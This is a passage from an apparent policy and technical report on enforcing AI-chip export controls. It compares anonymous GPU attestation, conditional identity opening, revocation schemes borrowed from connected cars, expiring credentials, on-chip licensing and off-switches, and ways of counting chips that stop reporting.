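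The slow cryptography runs after the response times are measured, so it does not loosen the distance limit. A GPU that takes 40 ms to answer a request from Singapore encrypts zero, because it could be in many permitted places. The rule can depend on the signer's identity, so it can exempt a GPU licensed for China without revealing the licence to verifiers.

Libert and colleagues had bank transfers and library loans in mind, so an engineer would still have to design the location version and measure how fast a GPU can run it. They offer one reasonably efficient construction. They also offer a lattice-based one, which should withstand quantum computers, but they describe it as only a first feasibility result.

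### Who certifies the location

The proof shows that the GPU applied the rule to the landmarks' records, but it cannot show that the records are true. The landmarks' operators therefore certify the condition, and the opener will repeat any mistakes they make. The earlier database error, which placed two Singapore landmarks in Wuhan, would cause every lawful GPU that answered both quickly to encrypt its identity.

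The revocation manager can undo a mistaken block by deleting the entry from its list, but nobody can undo a mistaken opening, because BIS has already learned who owns the GPU. At the error rates in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, an opener that acted on every flag would identify five lawful GPUs for each diverted one.

The opener should therefore wait for the same review of the landmarks' evidence that comes before a block. In message-dependent opening, this review fits naturally before the admitter issues a token. A bifurcated signature already contains the identity when it arrives, so the people who hold shares of the decryption key would have to do the review.

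An opened name does have one advantage for an innocent owner. Investigators can ask the owner to show the GPU to an inspector and then close the case without revoking anything.

### How connected cars do it

The closest working precedent comes from cars that broadcast their position and speed to one another up to ten times a second. Each car must be able to trust the messages it receives, but nobody should be able to use them to follow a driver. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American solution, which an industry consortium developed with the Department of Transportation. It uses ordinary certificates instead of group signatures. Each car gets at least 20 nameless certificates a week and switches between them, and separate organisations keep the records that could link those certificates to one another.

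- The registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but cannot read them.
- The certificate authority makes the certificates but does not know which cars receive them.
- Two linkage authorities each supply half of a number that goes into every certificate, and each computes its half from a secret seed for that car.
- The misbehaviour authority investigates complaints.

If a car broadcasts false positions, these organisations revoke it in five steps.

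1. Other cars send the suspicious messages, with their certificates, to the misbehaviour authority.
2. The misbehaviour authority gets the encrypted halves of the numbers from the certificate authority. It asks a linkage authority whether two certificates belong to the same car, and the answer can be a simple yes or no.
3. Once it is satisfied that the car is at fault, it obtains from the certificate authority a hash of the request that produced the certificate.
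4. It passes the hash to the registration authority, which refuses the car any new certificates but does not reveal which car it is.
5. Both linkage authorities hand over the car's current seeds, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them. Other cars use the seeds to recognise and reject the car's remaining certificates.

Each week's seed is a hash of the previous one, so anyone who has one seed can calculate later seeds but not earlier ones, which keeps the revoked car's past journeys private.

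Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the certificate and linkage authorities require proof that each request is authorised, limit the number of requests and keep logs for regular audits. They also insist that certain pairs of authorities belong to different organisations. For example, a company that ran both the registration authority and the certificate authority would know which certificates belonged to which car.

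This system blocks a car without identifying it to the investigators. For export control, the registration authority would also have to disclose the chip's permanent certificate. Revocation is also harder to reverse than it needs to be for GPUs, since a revoked car can return only by repeating its initial setup.

Distributing the published list would not be an obstacle. A list of 10,000 cars takes about 400 KB, so a list of 450,000 chips would take about 18 MB. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that distributing such lists on time is still difficult in dense traffic, but data centres have much better connections than cars.

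The cost is harder to judge. *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*, a law firm's summary, gives an official estimate of $135 to $300 per new vehicle. That covers everything a car would need, including the radio, and even $300 is 1% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. But the designers expected to spread the cost of the authorities over 300 million vehicles, and there are far fewer advanced GPUs.

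For vehicle-to-vehicle communication, arranging trust has taken longer than developing the technology. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed in January 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle broadcasts in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023). Several companies now run credential systems for real vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024). Yet *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from the industry association 5GAA, found that the United States and Canada still had no common policy for operating them. That was 21 years after Boneh and colleagues cited the American car project as a reason to want short group signatures. A regulator who plans to divide an opening key among a chip maker, a government agency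 and foreign auditors should expect the negotiations to take longer than the engineering.

### From one GPU to a shipment

Identifying the chip is worth the effort because it leads to other chips. Suppose the opener decrypts the report from Wuhan and gets a serial number. NVIDIA's sales records show which server builder bought that GPU. The builder's records show that it went into one of 125 four-GPU servers in a single order. The distributor sold all 125 to one reseller, which delivered them to a data-centre company in Malaysia.

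Investigators now know which company should have the 500 GPUs, so they ask it to let each one identify itself to a nearby landmark. If only 100 do so from Malaysia, 400 GPUs worth about $12 million ($30,000 each) are missing. An inspector who had earlier counted 125 servers with the right serial-number stickers would also know that at least one was a replica, like those in the Super Micro case.

An anonymous block would have affected only one GPU. With the order records, NVIDIA can revoke the credentials of all 400, even though only one sent an incriminating report. Boneh and colleagues show how to extend their scheme to exclude chosen members while the rest continue signing. The reseller's other orders are also worth checking.

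This changes how much a regulator can achieve with rare mistakes. Suppose each of the 500 GPUs has an independent 1% chance of sending an incriminating report. Blocking would stop about five of them. The chance that at least one reports, and so leads investigators to the whole order, is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

That figure is too optimistic because mistakes are not independent. A single firewall setting may determine whether any GPU in the building can reach a landmark. If all 500 report or none do, the chance falls back to 1%. The real figure is somewhere in between and depends on how many holders the order was split among.

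Tracing can also fail because the opener provides only the identity that the issuer recorded. Any further tracing depends on sales records from a long chain of small resellers, some of which may no longer exist. A mandatory register of chip locations and users, which Rehman wants in the Chip Security Act, would make an opened report much more useful.

Investigators can also open a report without revoking the GPU. The holder would notice a block but not an opening, so investigators can follow the supply chain while the GPU keeps reporting. Public logs of openings therefore need some delay to avoid alerting the holder. The auditors could publish the number of openings immediately and the details after each case ends.

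### The case against an opener

Lawful owners have reason to fear that the opener will later identify chips for other purposes. A government that can identify GPUs in China may later want to identify GPUs owned by a company it is investigating for something else. The Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce name new destinations of concern, so the forbidden region could grow without a new law. Under an ordinary group signature scheme, the opener could apply the new rule to years of saved reports.

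Bifurcated signatures largely prevent this retroactive use. A report that contained zero when the GPU sent it will always contain zero, and the owner can see the new rule before signing under it. Bifurcated signatures do not stop a government from imposing a broader rule for future reports, and an owner whose customers demand attestation may have little choice but to accept it.

Stolen keys are a separate danger, and the designs differ most in how much a thief would gain.

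| Design | What it takes to open a report | What a thief with every key could open |
|---|---|---|
| Single opener | One key | Every saved report |
| Split key | Enough of the shares | Every saved report |
| Message-dependent opening | The opener's key and a token for the message | Every saved report |
| Bifurcated signature | The opener's key, if the report met the condition | Only reports that met the condition |

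Splitting the key that opens reports makes it harder to steal, because a thief has to break into several organisations. It helps less against coercion, because an American court or government may be able to compel every shareholder if all of them are American companies or agencies. Foreign shareholders would help, but one in the holder's own country might refuse to open reports that embarrass local businesses. If five shareholders were in different countries and any three could open a report, no single government could block an investigation, and two governments together could not run one in secret.

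Foreign customers may distrust the arrangement even if it works well, since few of them could check it themselves. A conditional opener would still give them more privacy than they have now, because today's certificates identify every GPU to NVIDIA unconditionally. That is less persuasive to a customer who compares the arrangement with EPID, which has no opener. If anonymous attestation is meant to win the cooperation of suspicious buyers, adding an opener makes it less effective at doing so.

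### Why holders would stop reporting

Opening also gives holders a stronger reason to stay silent. In the reporting model, the break-even chance of exposure, $B/(B+E)$, was about 0.5% with an income of $B = \$500$ and an exposure cost of $E = \$100{,}000$. Now suppose that an opened report exposes the whole order, and that the holder loses a supplier and future deliveries worth $2 million. Then

$$\frac{500}{2{,}000{,}500} \approx 0.025\%,$$

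or one in 4,000. The holder has to be twenty times as confident of escaping notice before sending a single report.

Conditional opening does not help with this, because the condition protects only owners in permitted places. Bifurcated signatures may make evasion easier. Signers know in advance whether a signature will be traceable and can decide not to sign, which Libert and colleagues count as an advantage. A holder in Wuhan could let the GPU answer the landmarks, look at the reply times and cut the connection before the final report. The landmarks would still have the timed replies, so the revocation manager could block the GPU, but nobody could identify it.

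A regulator could make some GPUs traceable without telling holders which ones. Libert and colleagues describe an older design that works this way, called accountable tracing signatures. When a member joins, the authority decides whether that member will always be traceable, and never tells them. If the issuer secretly made 1% of GPUs traceable, an order of 500 would almost certainly include some. But the issuer would have to choose before any GPUs had been diverted, so most of the traceable ones would belong to lawful owners, who would have no way of knowing. This would confirm the suspicion of being traceable that anonymous attestation is supposed to remove.

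Some holders would still take the risk. A cloud company that sells confidential computing on all 500 GPUs earns $250,000 a month from attestation at the same rate. If the GPUs all pass or all fail together, and failure costs $2 million, its break-even chance of exposure is

$$\frac{250{,}000}{2{,}250{,}000} \approx 11\%.$$

Such a company might keep reporting against a weak location check, and one opened report could then lead investigators to its whole stock.

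## Letting the credential lapse unless location is proved

Blocking and opening both depend on the diverted chip sending an incriminating report, which a careful holder can avoid. *Non-renewal* doesn't require such a report. The issuer gives each chip a credential that lasts, say, 30 days, and replaces it only if the chip proves that it is in a permitted place. A GPU in Wuhan that answers the landmarks slowly, or not at all, can't prove this, so its credential expires even if nobody has noticed that the GPU moved.

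Requiring proof that a chip is in a permitted place, instead of proof that it is in a forbidden one, means that a slow reply hurts the holder rather than helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if its replies cannot rule that out. This would also penalize lawful chips with bad connections, which might fail more often than they pass in places with few landmarks. An issuer should therefore build a dense network of landmarks before it starts refusing renewals.

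### One renewal cycle

Suppose a GPU in Malaysia has a credential that expires today.

1. The GPU contacts the issuer and identifies itself with its permanent device certificate.
2. Nearby landmarks time its signed replies and send their records to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the area these timings allow lies entirely in permitted territory.
4. The GPU sends its secret key $f$ in disguised form. The issuer signs it for the next 30 days without seeing it, and the GPU removes the disguise.
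5. Until the new credential expires, the GPU attests anonymously. Each attestation includes a zero-knowledge proof that the GPU holds a current credential.

Verifiers accept the old credential for another 7 days, so a GPU that fails the check can try again.

The fourth step uses a *blind signature*. The simplest kind uses RSA, a common signature method. Suppose the issuer's public numbers are 33 and 3, its private number is 7, and the GPU wants a signature on the number 5. The GPU picks a random number, 2, and sends $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer computes $7^7$, which is 28 modulo 33, and sends it back. The GPU divides by 2 and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because $14^3$ is 5 modulo 33, but the issuer has seen neither 5 nor 14. Anonymous attestation needs a more elaborate signature that works with zero-knowledge proofs, but the blinding has the same purpose.

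At renewal, the issuer learns which GPU's credential it is renewing, when, and roughly where the GPU is. It therefore gets a monthly inventory of every chip in good standing, which some owners wanted to keep from NVIDIA. It can't connect a later attestation to a particular renewal, so it doesn't learn which customers a GPU serves or how often. Customers and marketplaces still can't count an owner's GPUs by comparing signatures.

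Details outside the cryptography can still reveal which GPU is attesting. If every credential expired at its own exact second, the expiry time would identify the GPU. If 100,000 chips share one expiry date, the date only places a chip in a group of up to 100,000. Spreading the dates evenly over 30 days avoids a monthly rush of renewals but cuts the group to about 3,300, unless the chip proves only that its date has not passed. A GPU that renews and then attests to a bank a minute later from the same internet address is also easy to recognise if the issuer and the bank compare records.

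The GPU should keep the same key $f$ when it renews its credential. If it generated a new key each month, a pair that the revocation manager listed in November would no longer match the GPU in December.

The issuer must also avoid issuing credentials in advance. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes an industry recommendation to load each car with about 1,500 temporary certificates, enough for a year. Refusing new certificates to such a car has no effect until the old ones run out. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) gives a delay of up to 7 days for a car that stores a week's supply, and notes that a car with three years' supply would not request more until the three years were over.

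### Choosing how long a credential lasts

If someone moves a GPU to China just after its credential renews, the GPU has 30 days until the credential expires and then 7 days' grace, or 37 days in all. If the move falls at a random point in the cycle, the credential has 15 days left on average, which makes the average total 22 days. A smuggler can choose when to ship, so a regulator should plan for something closer to 37 days, although the GPU will spend part of that time in transit.

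The other drawback is that some lawfully held chips will lose their credentials too. Suppose the issuer covers 100,000 chips, and in each cycle 0.1% of them fail for innocent reasons that nobody fixes within the grace period. Then 100 lawfully held chips lose their credentials every cycle, or about 1,200 a year. The table shows the effect of changing the credential's lifetime while keeping the 7-day grace period.

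| Credential life | Longest time a diverted chip stays valid | Average time | Lawful chips that lapse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 days | 10.5 days | 5,200 |
| 30 days | 37 days | 22 days | 1,200 |
| 90 days | 97 days | 52 days | 400 |

To choose between these, a regulator has to compare two harms. Let $a$ be the harm from one diverted chip staying valid for one day, and $c$ the harm from one lawful chip losing its credential. If 200 chips are diverted each year and a credential lasts $L$ days, the yearly harm is

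$$200\,a\left(\frac{L}{2} + 7\right) + 100\,c\,\frac{365}{L},$$

which is smallest when

$$L = \sqrt{365\,\frac{c}{a}}.$$

A 30-day life is best if a wrongful lapse is about as bad as two and a half days of a diverted chip's validity. If it is as bad as ten days, the best life is about 60 days. (The 200 diversions are illustrative. With four times as many, the best life would be half as long.)

### When only the attestation lapses

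In the weak form of non-renewal, verifiers reject a chip with an expired credential, but the chip goes on computing.

Letting credentials lapse reaches far more chips than blocking does, because it needs no incriminating reports. Soon after verifiers began to demand renewed credentials, they would reject all of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips except any that wrongly passed the location check. Nobody would have to update the smuggled chips for this to work.

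Restoring a chip is also simple, because a GPU that comes back to Singapore can pass the next check and get a new credential without an appeal. The issuer still has a record of the gap, which may be worth asking about.

But a GPU with an expired credential, like one that never reports, gets no benefit from attestation and can still train models. A company in China that sells confidential computing would lose that business within 37 days, but the laboratory in Shanghai would not notice. The weak form mainly helps the issuer learn which chips have lapsed credentials, so that it can ask their owners why.

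NVIDIA could introduce the weak form without anonymous attestation by replacing its device certificates with ones that expire after a month. That would give its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds a technical consequence.

### Licences that the chip enforces

In the strong form, the chip itself stops or slows down unless it gets a fresh licence. The Chip Security Act's June text would not direct the Commerce Department to require this, so a government would need another legal basis or a willing manufacturer.

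The most developed proposal is *offline licensing*, in which the chip itself checks a signed licence and can compute without a connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version for existing chips. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains one chip's identifier, the licence's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. Petrie's example allowance of $10^{15}$ cycles would last about a week on a GPU running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

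1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before. It also checks that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence's number, so that nobody can use it twice, and starts counting down the allowance.
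5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's licence does not mention location. A regulator could make location a condition by signing a new licence only after the chip passes a location check.

The 37-day limit does not apply to this design, because the meter counts clock cycles and a GPU runs none while it sits in a crate. Switching the GPU off cancels the rest of its current licence, but any unused licences in its memory remain valid. Petrie would let a chip store several licences to spare lawful owners interruptions, and would require owners to prove that they had used the old ones before they received more. A regulator worried about smuggling would want to keep the number of stored licences small.

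#### What the chip needs

Petrie considers two hardware features essential. One is a check on the firmware that also stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the licensing code. The other is permanent memory that the owner cannot easily alter, which records the licences the chip has used. (A chip without such memory could instead request authorisation every time it starts.) NVIDIA's public documentation implies that the H100 has both features but does not specify how much of that memory is free. Room to record 100 licences would be enough for about eight years of monthly licences or just over three months of daily ones.

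In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that in the best case companies could deploy it within a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still rated remote disablement as needing research, a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie expects that attackers with physical access and expensive equipment could defeat the firmware version on some chips, though perhaps not reliably on thousands.

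Existing chips can therefore probably take the update, but their owners have to install it. Petrie suggests a legal duty to do so, or making the update a condition of warranty cover or of easier approval for future purchases. None of these would persuade the laboratory in Shanghai, which has no usable warranty and is outside American jurisdiction. Chips that smugglers have already delivered would keep working. The update would mainly affect chips that already have it when they are diverted.

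#### Slowing the chip down

A chip without a licence need not stop completely. Ansari describes a RAND scheme that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance, so a month's training would take more than eight years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2025) points to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Under a milder penalty that IAPS suggests, a chip that can't verify its location would exchange data with other chips more slowly until the owner explains. That would hamper training a large model across many GPUs but leave a hospital's single server mostly usable.

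### Off-switches built into the silicon

Firmware runs in one place, so one successful attack can defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each new chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as routing data, and stops when its authorisation runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

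Each block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner. The regulator signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer wired into the circuit, and then adds to its allowance. The block contains no secret that an attacker could extract. It needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

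Two details make this design much stricter on smuggled chips than the firmware version. A licence works only for a number that the block has just generated, so an owner can't save licences for later. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If a smuggler unplugs a server in Malaysia and plugs it in again in Wuhan, its GPUs won't work until a regulator authorises them. If authorisation requires a location check, the time a diverted chip can keep computing falls from weeks to almost nothing. However, lawful owners also need a new authorisation after every power cut.

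All of this needs new chips. Ansari says that embedded off-switches, like remote disablement, lack a working prototype, and cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate a chip's physical design and that a flaw in them could stop lawful work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a possible middle course, a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would require access to the hardware, so this approach wouldn't reach the chips already in China either.

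The strong form doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware licensing as a way to supplement ordinary export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. If licensing stopped nine in ten diverted chips from working, it would harm the laboratory in Shanghai more than a perfect system for revoking attestations would.

### Cars that revoke themselves

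Research on connected cars has dealt with the related problem of making a device disable its own credentials against its owner's wishes. *REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an authority broadcast an order quoting the pseudonym on an offending message. Only the car with that pseudonym responds. A trusted component that the driver doesn't control deletes all the car's pseudonyms, and the authority never learns whose car it was. Applied to GPUs, the revocation manager could broadcast the pair $(B', K')$ from the Wuhan report, and the GPU whose key matched the pair would stop signing.

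The obvious weakness is that the order can be blocked. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) argues that an attacker who controls a car's incoming messages can keep the order from reaching the component. The holder of a diverted GPU has the same control, because everything reaches the chip through the host computer.

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) solves this with regular signals called heartbeats. Förster and colleagues had informally suggested heartbeats earlier, but an attacker could have let those through while dropping the revocation orders. The newer design puts both in the same message.

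1. The authority regularly broadcasts a signed heartbeat, which contains the current time and a list of pseudonyms awaiting revocation.
2. The trusted component sets its internal time from the heartbeat. If one of its own pseudonyms is on the list, it stops signing.
3. If someone withholds the heartbeats, the component's time stands still, and everything it signs carries an old date. Other cars reject messages older than a fixed window, $T_v$.
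4. If the component later receives any genuine message dated more than $T_v$ ahead of its own time, it disables itself.

This gives a firm limit on how long revocation takes. After the authority lists a car at time $t$, an attacker can keep the car's component from learning of any time later than $t$. Other cars accept its messages until their own clocks pass $t + T_v$, and those clocks may run up to $T_v$ behind. The last acceptance therefore comes no later than

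$$t + 2T_v.$$

With a window of 30 seconds, the limit is 60 seconds. Scopelliti and colleagues confirmed the design's guarantees with a program that checks proofs about security protocols, and then simulated 400 cars, of which 10% were malicious. The simulated network delivered only one heartbeat in five on time. When the malicious cars passed on their heartbeats normally, the median time to revocation was 17 seconds. When they dropped every heartbeat that listed them, it rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40. The median fell to 20 seconds when other cars also checked the list themselves. (These figures leave out cars that had already stopped sending accepted messages before the authority listed them.)

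A GPU would not need to be revoked that quickly. With a daily heartbeat and a 7-day window, a listed GPU would lose its standing within 14 days, and a lawful data centre could be offline for most of a week without trouble. Scopelliti and colleagues write that their design also works with Direct Anonymous Attestation.

The heartbeats do not test location. The holder in Wuhan could pass on every one of them and keep the GPU in good standing until somebody listed it, so a regulator would still have to detect the GPU first. Only requiring proof of location for renewal removes that need. A revoked car can also still drive. Its component stops signing messages, which is enough for road safety because the danger comes from false messages. In export control the danger comes from the computing, so the missing signal would also have to stop the processor, as it does in Petrie's designs.

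### Outages and isolated sites

A licence server failure would do more damage under the strong form than the weak one. Under the weak form, the seven-day grace period would protect everyone who was in good standing when a five-day outage began. A longer outage would interrupt confidential computing and, under the strong form, would also shut down chips at hospitals and banks that have done nothing wrong. Petrie's 2025 design would issue licences that last for days, to give engineers time to restore the connection, and would keep satellite links or physical storage devices ready as backups. Destroying every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips, so he recommends keeping encrypted copies in different parts of the world.

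A few mistaken refusals do more damage in a large cluster than their number suggests. If 10,000 GPUs train one model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly losing its licence in a month, about ten will stop, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

Training programs often need every GPU to finish a step before any can start the next, so in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, one stopped GPU can hold up the rest until the operator replaces it. Operators already keep spares for ordinary breakdowns. It would be much harder for them to recover if one bad network link made the whole building fail its location check, so a regulator should prefer warnings and gradual slowing to a sudden stop.

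Petrie's 2024 design suits data centres without outside connections fairly well. The owner sends the regulator a list of chip identifiers, by email if necessary, and gets licences back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that the owner could receive a licence on physical media. The 2025 design is more awkward, because each chip must send out about 10 kB of fresh random numbers for every round of licences, or about 50 MB for a site with 5,000 GPUs. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a security officer could not easily confirm that no secrets were leaving with them.

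Neither design lets a landmark time a chip that has no outside connection, so an inspector would have to visit and vouch for the chip's location. One visit to a site with thousands of GPUs could support many renewals, but the licences should then be short enough that the owner can't move the GPUs long before the next visit.

### Who can refuse a licence

Foreign buyers' more basic objection is that whoever issues the licences can stop issuing them. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering, because the power to disable chips remotely would give one country leverage that many others would find unacceptable. A Gulf government that bought 50,000 licensed GPUs would depend on Washington's goodwill every month for as long as it used them.

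That fear is reasonable, because the designers have wider uses in mind. Petrie wrote in 2024 that regulators could delay licences generally if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for AI development. There may be good reasons to want such a button, but a buyer who agrees to monthly licences to prevent smuggling would also have accepted the pause button.

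Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. If a licence needs $k$ signatures out of $n$, then $n - k + 1$ regulators must refuse to block it. With five regulators and four signatures required, any two can shut down a buyer's chips. Requiring only two signatures raises that number to four, which protects the buyer much better, but any two lenient or corrupt regulators could then license a hall of smuggled GPUs in Wuhan. The United States would probably want a high threshold and its customers a low one. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

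Clear rules would help at any threshold. The issuer could promise to renew automatically whenever a chip proves it is in a permitted place, to give reasons for each refusal, and to grant a temporary licence during an appeal. These promises would depend on courts to enforce them, and a government in a serious dispute might break them.

Anonymous renewal would be a technical safeguard against the issuer singling out one company's GPUs by their certificates, though the issuer could still refuse everyone in a particular country. Instead of showing its device certificate, the GPU would prove that it holds a current credential and pass the location check, and the issuer would sign the next credential without seeing it. The issuer would also lose its monthly census. But when a credential lapsed, the issuer would not know which chip had failed to renew, so an investigator would not know which owner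 to ask.

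## Detecting and following up chips that stop reporting

A careful holder never lets a diverted GPU send a report, so a regulator's evidence of diversion will usually be missing reports. Lawful chips also stop reporting, and the two cases look the same from outside.

| Innocent cause | How long the silence lasts | What the owner could show |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Until the repair, or for good | The faulty GPU |
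| Transit | Days or weeks | The carrier's tracking records |
| Storage | Until somebody installs the GPU | The GPU in its box |
| A site with no outside connection | As long as the GPU stays there | The GPU, to a visiting inspector |
| Retirement | For good | Proof of destruction |

With today's certificates, the regulator could at least tell which GPUs are missing, by comparing the certificates in the reports with those of the GPUs NVIDIA sold. If the reports are anonymous, it can only count the missing GPUs, by subtracting the number of reports from the number of GPUs, and can't tell whose they are.

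### Counting chips without naming them

If reports are fully unlinkable, the regulator can't even work out how many chips are missing by subtracting the number that reported from the number sold. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia buys 200 GPUs and ships 150 of them to China. If each of the remaining 50 reports four times in November, the regulator receives 200 valid reports and can't tell that they came from only 50 GPUs. The count would also be wrong for honest owners, since a GPU might report again whenever it restarts.

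Epoch pseudonyms fix this because each chip uses the same pseudonym for all its reports in a period. The 50 GPUs produce 50 different pseudonyms in November, however often they report, so the regulator can see that 150 are missing. All the landmarks must use the same base to calculate the pseudonyms. Otherwise, a GPU that reported to both Singapore and Kuala Lumpur would count as two.

The regulator should also count as present only the GPUs whose replies prove they are in a permitted place, and count separately those whose replies were too slow to prove this. Otherwise a GPU in Wuhan could reply slowly and be counted as present.

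### One cohort of 10,000

Suppose a cohort has 10,000 GPUs, of which 200 are diverted and never report. In any month, 3% of the others also fail to report, for ordinary reasons. (These figures are illustrative.) The number of silent GPUs is

$$200 + 0.03 \times 9{,}800 = 494,$$

and 200 of the 494, or about 40%, are diverted.

With no diversion, the regulator would expect about 300 silent GPUs. If each GPU failed independently, that total would typically vary by about 17 from month to month, so a count of 494 would be alarming. But GPUs in one building fail together, and a single network fault at a site with 200 GPUs would produce the same excess. The regulator also needs to know the ordinary rate of silence fairly precisely. If it were 5% instead of 3%, 500 GPUs would be silent with no diversion.

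Even a regulator that is sure something is wrong can't identify any of the 494. It could ask all owners to have their GPUs identify themselves, but that would end the anonymity of 9,800 lawful GPUs to find 200 diverted ones.

### Fifty cohorts of 200

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs belong to 50 customers with 200 each, and each report shows which customer's GPU sent it. If one customer diverted its whole order, it would have 200 silent GPUs, while the others would have about six each and rarely more than 11. Scattered faults could not silence all 200. A site-wide outage or a late delivery could, but the regulator would know which company to ask.

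The method is weaker against a customer who diverts only a few GPUs. If five of a customer's 200 GPUs are diverted, about 11 will be silent, but about two of the 49 honest customers will also have 11 or more silent GPUs by chance. If the 200 diverted GPUs came from all 50 customers, four from each, every cohort would have about ten silent GPUs and none would stand out. Small cohorts are therefore mainly useful for detecting concentrated diversion. This suits the purpose of enforcement, which Feldgoise told Tavenner is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

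Waiting longer also helps. If an honest GPU had an independent 3% chance of missing each month's report, its chance of missing three in a row would be

$$0.03^3 = 0.0027\%,$$

or about 0.3 GPUs out of 9,800. A regulator with a list of names could simply compare three monthly lists. With monthly pseudonyms it can't, because it doesn't know whether December's silent GPUs are the same as November's. A pseudonym that lasted three months would solve this, since one report at any time in the quarter would mark the GPU as present. The cost is that landmarks could link a GPU's reports for three months, and the regulator would learn of a diversion later. (Some innocent silence would survive the longer wait, because a GPU at an isolated site is silent every month.)

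### What the smaller cohort gives away

The regulator can trace a report from a small cohort to one customer's 200 GPUs, whereas a report from the large cohort could have come from any of 10,000 GPUs and 50 customers. From the monthly count and the location evidence, the regulator can also learn how many working GPUs the small cohort's customer has and roughly where they are, which is much of the inventory that anonymous attestation was supposed to hide. Over a year, the regulator could see that customer expand, suffer an outage or close a site.

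The customer keeps some privacy because the regulator still can't tell which of the 200 GPUs sent a report or follow one GPU from period to period. Some anonymous credentials also let the chip choose which fields to show, so a GPU could show the customer's name when it attests to a landmark and hide it when it attests to a bank.

This tradeoff seems reasonable for large buyers, because the seller already knows how many GPUs it delivered to each. It is bad for a clinic with four GPUs, which would be almost as exposed as if it had reported by name. The regulator could put small buyers in a shared cohort, perhaps one for each reseller, and ask the reseller about any unusual gap in reporting.

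### What the register must record

An anonymous count and a roll call by name both need a register of the chips that should report, but the register needs different entries for each.

| | Roll call by name | Anonymous count |
|---|---|---|
| What silence reveals | Which GPUs are missing | How many of a customer's GPUs are missing |
| Record for each GPU | Certificate, serial number, owner, approved site, and whether it is in use, stored, in transit or retired | None for the count itself |
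| Record for each customer | Contact details | Contact details, and the numbers delivered, resold, retired and excused |
| After a resale | Change the owner's name | Adjust two customers' totals and move the GPU to the new owner's cohort |
| After a retirement | Mark the GPU as retired | Reduce the total and stop renewing the GPU's credential |

An anonymous count of reporting GPUs can miss an absent one if a GPU that its owner has declared dead still reports in its place. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verifying the decommissioning of any AI chip declared inoperable or obsolete, much as governments do for chemical and nuclear materials, so that nobody can secretly resell it.

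Once the count has raised suspicion, an inspector needs serial numbers to know which GPUs to look for. The seller's invoices can supply them.

BIS has no register of the chips each customer currently holds. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its licence applications and export filings record the total shipped to a customer over time, which can differ a good deal from what the customer holds today. General record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is data centres that BIS has approved in advance, known as Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

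Several proposals aim to fill the gap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that sellers apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale and relocation. IAPS recommends combining a central register with delay-based location checks. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that re-exporters and foreign governments everywhere would cooperate, which makes resale abroad difficult to cover.

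A register covers only the chips that someone has entered in it. Avellar and Grunewald cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which missed Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme partly because its early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. A regulator that checked only registered chips could make a similar mistake, so it also needs customs data, intelligence and tips.

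### How many chips really break

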